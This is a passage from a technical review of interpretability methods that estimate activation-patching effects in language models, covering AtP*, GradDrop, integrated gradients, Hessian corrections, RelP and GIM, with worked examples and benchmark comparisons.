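$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(G_j - G_k), \qquad G_k = \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_k}.$$

Under saturation, the sum is tiny because the products $A_j A_k$ are tiny. It is also tiny if the heavily weighted positions carry similar information, because then $G_j$ and $G_k$ are nearly equal. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores leaves the output unchanged, because softmax moves the weight to the other position, which has the same value. An exact patch of one score would also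 show no effect. The gradient therefore captures the isolated effect correctly but misses the joint effect of suppressing both scores.

### Recomputing the attention weights

For saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For queries, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every query.
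2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the keys and attention weights, and use a backward pass to get the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply softmax. This gives the weights $A'_k$ that an actual patch of that query would produce.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient, and add up the products:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{query}} = \sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_k}.$$

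In the two-key example, suppose that moving all the attention from the second key to the first would raise the metric by 2. Ordinary attribution patching estimates the effect of closing the gap at −0.005, whereas the corrected estimate is −1.0.

Some error remains because the method still uses a linear approximation for the rest of the network. When the values are fixed, a head's output is linear in its attention weights, so the corrected estimate for a query equals the attribution patching estimate for the resulting change in the head's output. It should therefore be about as reliable as estimates for head outputs usually are.

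Keys need more work. Patching the key at position $t$ changes the scores for the query at that position and at every later one, so the estimate sums over queries $q$ as well:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{key } t} = \sum_q \sum_k \left(A^{(t)}_{qk} - A_{qk}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{qk}}.$$

Here $A^{(t)}_{qk}$ is the weight after the patch. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, a direct calculation covers $T$ keys, up to $T$ queries for each key and up to $T$ weights for each query, so its cost grows with $T^3$. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ with a property of softmax. Changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another. If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a patch lowers the first to 0.4, the other two must share the remaining 0.6 in the ratio 2 to 1, which makes them 0.4 and 0.2. The new value of one weight therefore determines all the others:

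$$A^{(t)}_{qk} - A_{qk} = r\,\left(\mathbb{1}[k=t] - A_{qk}\right), \qquad r = \frac{A^{(t)}_{qt} - A_{qt}}{1 - A_{qt}}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[k=t]$ is 1 for the patched key and 0 for the rest. In the example, $r$ is −0.3 / 0.3, or −1. Substituting this into the estimate reduces each query's inner sum to

$$r\,\Big(G_{qt} - \sum_k A_{qk} G_{qk}\Big),$$

where $G_{qk}$ is the gradient with respect to $A_{qk}$. The sum in this expression is the same whichever key the researcher patches, so the program computes it once per query. The new weight on the patched key is also cheap to compute. The program converts the old weight to log odds, adds the change in score, and converts back.

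Correcting every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes. The value vectors and head outputs don't need the correction, because neither passes through the head's own softmax.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A unit's contribution to the residual stream persists to the end of the network, where it affects the logits directly. It also affects them indirectly, because later layers read that contribution and change their outputs in response. The direct and indirect effects can oppose each other, for instance when later components compensate for a patch.

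Suppose a patch has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. This can happen without any single nonlinearity being badly approximated. The indirect effect is nine times the size of the total, so any percentage error in it becomes nine times larger as a percentage of the total. If the estimated indirect effect were instead 10% too small, at −0.81, the estimated total would be 0.19. This overestimate matters less to a researcher who checks high-ranking units with exact patches, because the check will correct it.

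The repair, called GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by removing the paths through one layer at a time. In a model with $L$ layers, it works like this for each pair of prompts:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and record every unit's patch step $\delta$.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$. Run a backward pass in which the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream is zero. This has the same effect as holding the layer's output at its clean value, so the estimate leaves out every path through layer $\ell$.
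3. Multiply the modified gradient by each unit's patch step to get an estimate $\hat{\Delta}_\ell$.
4. Repeat for every layer, average the absolute values of the $L$ estimates, and multiply by $L/(L-1)$:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GradDrop}} = \frac{L}{L-1}\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|\hat{\Delta}_\ell| = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|\hat{\Delta}_\ell|.$$

One of the $L$ estimates is always zero, because dropping the unit's own layer removes the unit's whole effect. The factor $L/(L-1)$ compensates for this. If the unit acts only directly, the other $L-1$ estimates all equal the ordinary estimate, and the factor makes the final score equal it too.

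In the example above, suppose the model has 12 layers, the unit is in layer 4, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 9. Dropping layer 4 gives 0, dropping layer 9 gives 1.00, and dropping any of the other ten layers leaves the faulty total of 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10, ten times the ordinary estimate. This score matches the true effect only by coincidence, since the same unit would score 0.038 in a 36-layer model. GradDrop can raise a unit's ranking, but its score doesn't measure the unit's effect and loses the sign.

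GradDrop could create new false negatives by lowering scores that were already correct. Kramár and colleagues show that it can't lower them by much if most later layers play no part in a unit's effect. If $n$ later layers matter, the GradDrop score is at least $(L-n-1)/(L-1)$ times the ordinary one. With 36 layers, of which 5 matter, that lower bound is about 86%. A score can become much larger than the ordinary estimate only if effects along different paths cancel heavily. The argument that GradDrop raises the score enough when cancellation occurs is less rigorous. It depends on assumptions that they consider likely, and they rely on their experiments to confirm it.

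There is little evidence that cancellation caused the false negatives in those experiments. For the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranks improved most under GradDrop, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of the direct effect by that of the total effect. The hypothetical unit above would have a ratio of 10. The three neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects can't be cancelling. Two of its indirect paths might cancel each other, which GradDrop could also reveal, but the ratio doesn't test for that.

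GradDrop is the most compute-intensive part of AtP*. It needs $L$ backward passes instead of one, although reusing intermediate results can reduce this to $(L+1)/2$. It needs no extra forward passes, and it combines easily with the query and key correction because that combination only requires recomputing the gradients with respect to the attention weights.

### Testing AtP* against exact patching

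Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. One set of experiments covered attention units (the query, key, value and output vectors of every head), and another covered MLP neurons, read after the activation function. In both sets, they counted each unit separately at each token position. The metric was the negative log probability of the clean prompt's correct answer.

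The prompts ranged from tightly controlled pairs to nearly arbitrary ones. For neurons, the main pair was the Barcelona and Beijing one, since earlier research had linked factual recall to MLPs. For attention units, it was an indirect-object sentence about Michael and Jessica. Another pair was two unrelated snippets of ordinary text. Kramár and colleagues also used two larger sets, which they call distributions. One had 120 indirect-object pairs built from six names, and the other had 100 pairs that test whether the model writes "a" or "an" before a noun.

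Kramár and colleagues judged each method by its cost of verified recall, which is the total number of forward passes needed to find the $K$ units with the largest exact effects. This total includes the passes used to compute the estimates and those used to patch units exactly, in order of estimated rank, until all $K$ have been found. If the true top three units have estimated ranks of 1, 2 and 500, finding the top two takes 2 exact patches and finding the top three takes 500. They report each total relative to the $K$ exact patches that a perfect ordering would need.

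The measure barely penalizes false positives, so it suits a researcher who will verify the top of the list. It is less informative about studies that build a circuit from the top $K$ estimates without checking them, because an unimportant unit with a high estimate then takes the place of an important one.

Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives that didn't use gradients. These included running exact patching on units in random order, patching units in blocks and then searching the blocks with large effects, and patching random subsets. AtP* improved on plain attribution patching. Among attention units on the Barcelona pair in Pythia-12B, the query and key correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives. Among neurons on the same pair, GradDrop substantially improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. When Kramár and colleagues required finding only 90%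 of the top units instead of all of them, the curves showed that the false negatives left by AtP* were a small minority.

The results for the unrelated snippets were only somewhat worse, which suggests that the gradient estimate doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts. On the two larger sets, plain attribution patching still did well, especially with the query and key correction, but GradDrop helped less. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so a neuron whose effects cancel on one pair may get a reasonable score on the others, and averaging then raises its rank.

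Kramár and colleagues also average differently when defining importance and when estimating it. They define a unit's exact importance as the size of its average effect, but their estimate averages the sizes of its effects on individual pairs. A unit with effects of +0.5 on half the pairs and −0.5 on the rest has an exact importance of 0 and an estimated importance of 0.5. They chose this estimate deliberately, because positive and negative effects often cancel across prompts, and this cancellation combined with imprecise estimates could hide important units. This produces more false positives, which they again leave to verification.

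Based on these results, they suggest the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For attention units over many pairs, they suggest attribution patching with the query and key correction but without GradDrop. For neurons over many pairs, and for other units that don't feed immediately into a nonlinearity, they suggest plain attribution patching.

Comparisons between neurons and SAE latents usually average over many prompt pairs, so on this advice plain attribution patching is a defensible choice for the neurons. Zhang and colleagues later found that GradDrop barely improved estimates for neurons in Gemma-2-9B, even on individual prompts, which also supports this choice. The advice seems to cover latents too, since a latent's decoder direction enters the residual stream linearly, but Kramár and colleagues only discussed SAE latents and didn't test them.

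GradDrop's compute requirement is also a drawback when a researcher wants only a few units. In a 36-layer model such as Pythia-12B, it needs 36 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 72 forward passes. Verifying the top 50 units takes less compute than that if the plain estimates are already good.

The experiments have other limits. They tested whether the estimates ranked units correctly, not whether their magnitudes were right, and all the models came from one family. The results also depend on the direction of patching. When Kramár and colleagues measured exact effects by denoising instead of noising on the indirect-object set, AtP* did notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

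### A bound on what the estimate has missed

Even AtP* can miss important units. Patching every unit exactly would reveal them, but that is the computation the researcher wanted to avoid. Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check that needs less compute. It patches many units together, so each forward pass provides some evidence about every unit in the model.

Each pass patches a random subset of units at once, choosing each unit with a small probability $p$ (they tried 1% and 3%). For a given unit, let $\bar{\imath}_+$ be the average effect of patching the subsets that contain it and $\bar{\imath}_-$ the average effect of patching those that don't. The other units in each subset are random, so their contribution averages out, and the difference $\bar{\imath}_+ - \bar{\imath}_-$ estimates the given unit's effect.

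The difference is noisy for any one unit, but it can still rule out a large effect. Suppose the researcher has verified the top 1,024 units and wants to know whether any other unit has an effect of size $\theta$ or more. For each remaining unit, the test computes

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{\imath}_+ - \bar{\imath}_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}},$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of the two groups of subsets and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are their sizes. A large $t$ means the observed difference is too small to be consistent with an effect of size $\theta$. If the difference is 0.01 and its standard error (the denominator) is also 0.01, the test can rule out effects above about 0.033 with 99% confidence. With four times as many subsets and the same observed difference, the limit would fall to about 0.022.

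The bound for the whole model is the smallest $\theta$ that the test can rule out for every remaining unit. The calculation needs no correction for multiple comparisons, even though there may be millions of tests. Such corrections are needed when one success among many tests is enough to support a conclusion, but here every test must succeed, so the weakest result sets the confidence level.

In one of Kramár and colleagues' two examples, the bound fell fairly quickly to the size of the largest effect that AtP* had missed. In the other, which used a larger set of prompts and had no large false negative, the bound kept falling as samples accumulated. The check is especially efficient on larger prompt sets because each random subset can use a different prompt pair, whereas verifying a unit exactly means patching it on every pair.

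The bound depends on the units' effects being roughly additive. If units interact in pairs, the difference is off from the unit's isolated effect by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with all the others. A unit with an isolated effect of 0.10 and interactions summing to −5 would appear to have an effect of 0.05 at $p$ = 1%, so the bound could be too low. The test also assumes roughly normal data. Kramár and colleagues found this tended to hold when they checked, but suggest bootstrapping (resampling the data) as a safer option.

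A low bound is also less reassuring for behaviours that depend on many weak neurons, because it limits the effect of each missed unit separately. If 1,000 neurons each have an effect of 0.01, a bound of 0.02 would rule out none of them, yet together they could change the metric by as much as 10. A bound computed for neurons doesn't apply to latents in the same model, so comparing the two would require a separate bound for each.

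### Units whose influence passes through later attention

The query and key correction gives better estimates for queries and keys. It doesn't change the estimate for a neuron or latent in an earlier layer, even if that unit acts entirely through one of those queries. Suppose a patch changes such a unit's activation $a$ by $\delta$, and this changes the score gap in a later head, the attention weight and finally the metric. The contribution of this path to the unit's estimate is

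$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial A}\cdot\frac{dA}{ds}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\cdot\delta.$$

If the later head is saturated, the slope $dA/ds$ is still 0.00034, which makes the product almost zero. AtP* recomputes the softmax for a patch of the query itself. To correct the estimate for this unit, it would need a separate softmax calculation using the change in score that the unit causes, which AtP* doesn't do.

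In a related criticism, Zhang and Wang call AtP* and similar corrections incomplete because they use only local information about the patched component. This is true of the query and key correction when the unit of interest is upstream, although that correction recalculates the softmax exactly and doesn't use local curvature. The criticism fits GradDrop less well, since GradDrop changes the gradient through every layer and applies to upstream units too. But GradDrop can only remove paths, so it can't restore a path that is almost absent from the gradient because it runs through a saturated softmax.

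How much this matters depends on how far a single unit can move an attention score. A neuron that lowers the gap from 8 to 7.5 changes the attention weight by −0.00022, and the estimate is −0.00017, so the estimate is roughly right and the effect is negligible. Sixteen such neurons together would close the gap and change the weight by −0.50, but exact patches of the individual neurons would miss this too, because each patch measures one neuron's effect in isolation. A single latent that closes the gap alone has an exact effect of −0.50 but an estimate of −0.003, which is a false negative caused by the gradient approximation.

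Some latents strongly affect attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) used model weights to identify latents that should affect particular queries or keys in Gemma-2 models, then tested them by intervention. Depending on the experiment, the median effect on the targeted attention quantity was 43 to 2,161 times that of a matched baseline for queries, and 9 to 37 times for keys. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains whole attention patterns in terms of interactions between features.

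Work on learned directions that are not SAE latents suggests the same conclusion. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained single directions in the residual stream to have a large effect on the output. At most places inside the network, patching one of these directions changed the output more than patching the whole vector did. By freezing the later attention patterns, they found that the excess came mostly through attention. SAE training doesn't select directions for their effect on the output, so typical latents may behave differently. None of these studies measured how often saturation makes attribution patching miss a latent.

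Kramár and colleagues also describe an edge version of AtP* that would fix part of the problem. Like Syed and colleagues' method, it scores connections between units instead of whole units. For a connection from a neuron to a later query, it would linearly estimate how the neuron changes that query's attention scores, recompute the softmax exactly, and multiply the change in each attention weight by its gradient. For a connection into an MLP, it would estimate the change in a later neuron's pre-activation and then apply the activation function exactly. They leave GradDrop out of the edge version they recommend because separate scores for each connection already show which paths cancel.

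This takes a lot of compute because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of units. On a 100-token prompt, in a model with at least 64 dimensions per head, the correction makes scoring the connections into queries and keys take about 50 times as much compute. Precomputing how each neuron connects to every later neuron saves time but takes a lot of memory. In a 36-layer model whose MLPs are four times as wide as the residual stream, the matrices would be 35 times as large as the MLP weights. Kramár and colleagues calculate these compute and memory requirements but report no test of the edge version's accuracy.

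The edge version would also correct only the first step of each path. If a neuron in layer 5 writes directly to a saturated query in layer 9, the score for that connection would include the exact change in attention. If the neuron instead affects the query through an MLP in layer 6, the relevant connection runs from the neuron to the MLP. The effect of the rest of the path is still estimated with an ordinary gradient, which is nearly zero at the saturated softmax.

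## Corrections that use the patch path, curvature or modified gradients

A saturated softmax has a gradient near zero at the start of the patch path, but the gradient can grow along the path. When an attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.9, its slope becomes about 270 times larger. Some corrections therefore collect gradients along the whole path. Others add the second derivative at the starting point or change the rules of backpropagation. These methods differ widely in how much compute they need, and some don't estimate the isolated effect at all.

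### Integrated gradients for one unit

Integrated gradients began as a way to trace a network's output back to its inputs. To apply it to a single unit, a researcher moves the activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$ in $S$ steps, computes the gradient at each and averages the results. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that this works:

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\nabla M(a+t_k\delta)\cdot\delta.$$

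As $S$ grows, the sum converges to the isolated effect. Attribution patching is the case with a single gradient at $t=0$.

In the earlier two-key example, closing the score gap from 8 to 0 changes the attention weight by −0.50, but attribution patching estimates −0.003. Using the gradients at the midpoints of five equal intervals gives an estimate of −0.50. Using the gradients at the start of each interval instead gives −0.30, so the choice of points matters when there are few of them.

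The drawback is the amount of compute, because every unit needs its own $S$ forward and backward passes. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for a task. An exact patch takes one forward pass per head. Integrated gradients for one unit at a time therefore always takes more compute than the exact patch it approximates, but it is useful for checking a theory or a piece of code.

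### Integrated gradients for all units at once

Moving all the units together makes the method affordable. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which runs the model on blends of the two prompts. They score edges, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies the idea to whole components. With clean token embeddings $z$ and corrupted ones $z'$, a unit's score is

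$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \delta\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_a M\Big(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\Big).$$

Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$, so scoring every unit takes about five times as long as attribution patching. Blended prompts also make the KL divergence usable as the metric, since its gradient is zero only on the unpatched prompt.

When integrated gradients moves several units together, a unit's score need not converge to the effect of patching that unit alone, however many steps the researcher takes. Suppose two units $x$ and $y$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and either is enough to produce the answer, so the metric is $M = x+y-xy$. Patching $x$ alone doesn't change $M$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $1-y$, which stays at 0 while $y$ is 1, so integrated gradients for $x$ alone correctly gives 0. If both units move together, the gradient rises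 steadily from 0 to 1 as $y$ falls, and $x$ gets a score of −0.5. By symmetry, $y$ gets the same score, and the two add up to −1, the joint effect of patching both.

The score of −0.5 may be more useful for choosing a circuit, because a circuit can leave out either unit alone but will fail if it leaves out both. In a real network, the scores may not add up exactly, because only the embeddings move in a straight line and the later activations follow curved paths.

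Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with exact patching of edges on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects, higher than plain attribution patching achieved. But its average error was only slightly smaller, and its ranking of all edges was worse. It was better at identifying the most important edges, up to about the top 50, and its circuits were at least as faithful on every task. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP.

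More accurate estimates of patching effects did not always give more faithful circuits. On a task where the model names a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence found more faithful circuits than exact patching did. Exact patching did much better on indirect object identification, where its circuits quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when the metric was the logit difference.

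Marks and colleagues use a method between the two extremes, interpolating the activations of one sublayer at a time, such as one MLP. This takes a fresh set of passes for every sublayer. Units in the same sublayer still move together, so their effects aren't isolated either. Hanna and colleagues found the method about as good as EAP-IG for edges, but slower.

An alternative that needs less compute averages two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run. EAP-IG beat it on only one of the six tasks. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) used this average to find where in a model to evaluate SAEs. All these versions need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out for EAP-IG.

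### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang add the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion to the estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta.$$

HVP stands for Hessian-vector product. The program computes the gradient, multiplies it by $\delta$ and differentiates the result again, which gives $H\delta$ without ever storing the matrix $H$. The remaining error is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$. That can still be large for a long patch step, so Zhang and Wang also propose a multi-step version:

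1. Divide the patch step into $K$ equal sub-steps, $s=\delta/K$.
2. For sub-step $k$, set the unit to $a+(k-1)s$, run the model and compute the gradient $g_k$.
3. Differentiate $g_k\cdot s$ with respect to the activation to get $v_k$, the local Hessian times $s$.
4. Add $g_k\cdot s+\tfrac{1}{2}s\cdot v_k$ to the running total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the unit reaches $a+\delta$.

The error bound falls to $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$. In the two-key example, a single correction barely helps, but five sub-steps bring the estimate to −0.48. Integrated gradients with five midpoints does slightly better with half as many backward passes. Its error bound, under the same smoothness assumption, is $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(24S^2)$. These bounds therefore give no reason to expect the multi-step correction to beat midpoint gradients at equal compute.

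Zhang and Wang tested attention heads on 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the top-five error for nine of them. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
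| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
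| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

One step of correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on indirect objects, where the correction overshot, as already described, and a measure of how well the estimate ranks the top five heads fell from 1.00 to 0.70. This is awkward for a workflow that corrects only the units with a high reliability score, because those are by definition the units whose estimates a single step changes by the largest proportion, for better or worse. Zhang and Wang recommend at least three sub-steps in such cases.

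When the correction works, it can change which heads a researcher selects. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, using five sub-steps raised recovery of the true top five heads from 70% to 83%. At ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two.

Curvature doesn't easily explain some of the remaining error. When integrated gradients is applied to one head at a time, its error should approach zero as the number of steps grows, but on indirect objects in Pythia-410M it was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the metric changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimated patch differs from the measured one, for example in the token positions it covers. Zhang and Wang don't discuss this. Integrated gradients likewise left errors of 32 to 64% on factual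 completion, so the large top-five errors on that task may not all be due to the gradient approximation.

### Cross terms in a batched correction

The low cost of the Hessian correction depends on correcting all units in one calculation. The program joins their patch steps into a single vector $\delta$, computes $H\delta$ once, and reads off each unit's share:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\mathsf T}(H\delta)_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\mathsf T}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\mathsf T}H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

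Only the first term on the right is part of unit $i$'s isolated effect. The terms $\delta_i^{\mathsf T}H_{ij}\delta_j$ measure its interactions with units that an isolated patch would leave unchanged. In the example with $x$ and $y$, the first term is zero and the cross term gives each unit −0.5, the same score as when both move together. The scores match because the batched correction is the second-order approximation to integrated gradients with all activations moving at once.

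It is unclear which calculation produced each of Zhang and Wang's results. Their definitions and proofs concern the isolated correction, and they describe their circuit benchmark scores as exact for isolated edges. But they also describe a program that differentiates all components together and extracts each one's share. Their timings must also come from a batched calculation, since correcting all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on 100 examples took 5.8 seconds. The large accuracy gains for heads suggest that those runs either isolated each head or had small cross terms.

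An isolated correction needs a separate second backward pass for every unit, which takes more compute than patching that unit exactly. The Hessian correction therefore saves compute only when batched, and the batched version is accurate only when the cross terms are small. They may be small with 144 heads, but each unit has many more potential interactions when there are thousands of neurons or latents. A researcher could remove the cross terms without changing the isolated term by giving each unit's patch step a random sign and averaging over many draws, though Zhang and Wang don't report trying this.

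### RelP

Two other methods keep the single backward pass of attribution patching but replace some of its derivatives. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its replacement rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Its estimate is $\rho\cdot\delta$, where the coefficient $\rho$ replaces the gradient.

To compute $\rho$, the program treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. It also writes GeLU as $x\,P(x)$, where $P$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and treats $P(x)$ as a constant. In gated MLPs, it halves the gradient at the multiplication so that a product of two factors doesn't count twice. Attention keeps its ordinary derivatives in the experiments.

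RelP's GeLU rule replaces the slope at $x$ with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the GeLU curve at $x$. Setting an input of 2 to 0 lowers the GeLU output by 1.95. RelP's rule gives exactly 1.95, while the ordinary gradient gives 2.17. But lowering the input from 2 to 1 reduces the output by 1.11, for which RelP gives 0.98 and the gradient 1.09. The rule works better for patches that remove an activation than for patches that adjust it. Unlike integrated gradients, RelP has no setting that uses more compute to get closer to the exact effect.

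Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models, using the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. RelP had the higher Pearson correlation with exact patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were greatest for MLP outputs, where RelP raised the correlation from 0.195 to 0.992 in GPT-2 Small and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where the correlation fell from 0.979 to 0.962. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62, although attribution patching's were lower.

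These units are all whole vectors, on which attribution patching is known to work poorly, so the results don't show that RelP would improve estimates for individual neurons or latents. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on neurons and latents only by measuring the faithfulness of the resulting circuits, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's neuron circuits were more faithful than those from ten-step integrated gradients. Its latent circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, and more faithful once the attention and MLP reconstruction error terms were removed. Changing the estimator can therefore help one basis more than the other.

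### GIM

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate joint effects. It changes the backward pass in three places:

- **Softmax:** the program recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which makes them more even, and uses the new weights for the derivative. At a score gap of 8, this raises the slope from 0.00034 to 0.018, before any division by the temperature.
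- **Layer normalisation:** the program holds the scaling factor constant, as in RelP.
- **Products:** the program halves the gradient where two activations are multiplied, such as a query and a key.

The last rule is right when both factors depend on the patched activation and the patch reduces that activation to zero. If the product is $x^2$, moving $x$ from 3 to 0 changes it by −9. The gradient estimate is −18, and halving it gives the correct value. But if $x$ only moves from 3 to 2.9, the change is −0.59, the gradient estimate is −0.60 and the halved estimate is −0.30. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is also too coarse when a unit affects one factor more than the other.

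Edin and colleagues use the example of a firing squad to argue for measuring joint effects. If two soldiers both fire fatal shots, stopping only one doesn't save the victim, so testing each soldier separately would find neither responsible. Attention self-repair can hide the effect of a single attention score in the same way. In Llama-3.2-1B, their softmax change brought the gradient closer to the effect of suppressing the two largest attention scores together. The method assumes that any patch will alter all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive. A patch to an early unit may alter only one of them.

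Zhang and Wang tested GIM on isolated effects, and its top-five error was higher than that of plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases. For GPT-2 Small on indirect objects, the error was 55%, compared with 18% for plain attribution patching. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM recovered 24% of the true top five heads, compared with 46%. Zhang and Wang accept that this doesn't count against GIM for its intended purpose. They also describe changing only the softmax in their implementation. If they left out GIM's other two changes, they tested an incomplete version, and Edin and colleagues found that the three changes work much better together than separately.

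### A matched comparison, and a problem with its AtP* figures

Zhang and Wang also compared the methods on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, measuring relative error over all the units tested instead of the top five.

| Method | Attention heads | Pre-activation neurons | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% | 1× |
| AtP*, reimplemented | 2.9% | 33.8% | 1× |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% | 1× |
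| HVP, one step | 1.0% | 11.7% | 3× |

GIM does better than attribution patching here, although it did worse on the top five heads. An average over all the heads can improve while the estimates for the few important heads get worse.

The AtP* row needs more caution. Zhang and Wang had no official code and reimplemented the method from its description. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components "whose activation region changes under perturbation". Kramár and colleagues' GradDrop instead drops one layer at a time, which takes up to 24 backward passes in Pythia-410M and is inconsistent with 1× compute. Its scores also don't measure effect size, so relative error is an unsuitable test.

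The heads column is also hard to interpret, because the query and key correction doesn't change the estimate for a head's output. Zhang and Wang say they restrict the AtP* comparison to attention heads, yet they report a figure for neurons. The row may therefore be weak evidence about AtP* as its inventors designed it.

For neurons, the gain from the Hessian correction depends on whether the researcher measures them before or after the activation function. The correction cut the median error by 67% for pre-activations in Pythia-410M, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% for post-activations.

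### Circuit scores on the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) judges a method by the circuits it produces. It keeps the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of a model's edges, measures faithfulness $f(k)$, and summarises the whole curve in two numbers:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

A higher CPR is better. CPR uses signed scores, so methods do better on it when they leave out edges that work against the right answer, and it can exceed 1 when circuits outperform the full model. A lower CMD is better, and the sign of the scores doesn't affect it. The table gives CPR. Its exact-patching and GIM columns come from Edin and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and Wang.

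| Model and task | Exact patching | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 2.30 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.11 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 1.21 | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | – | 1.28 | 3.29 | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
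| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | – | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | – | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

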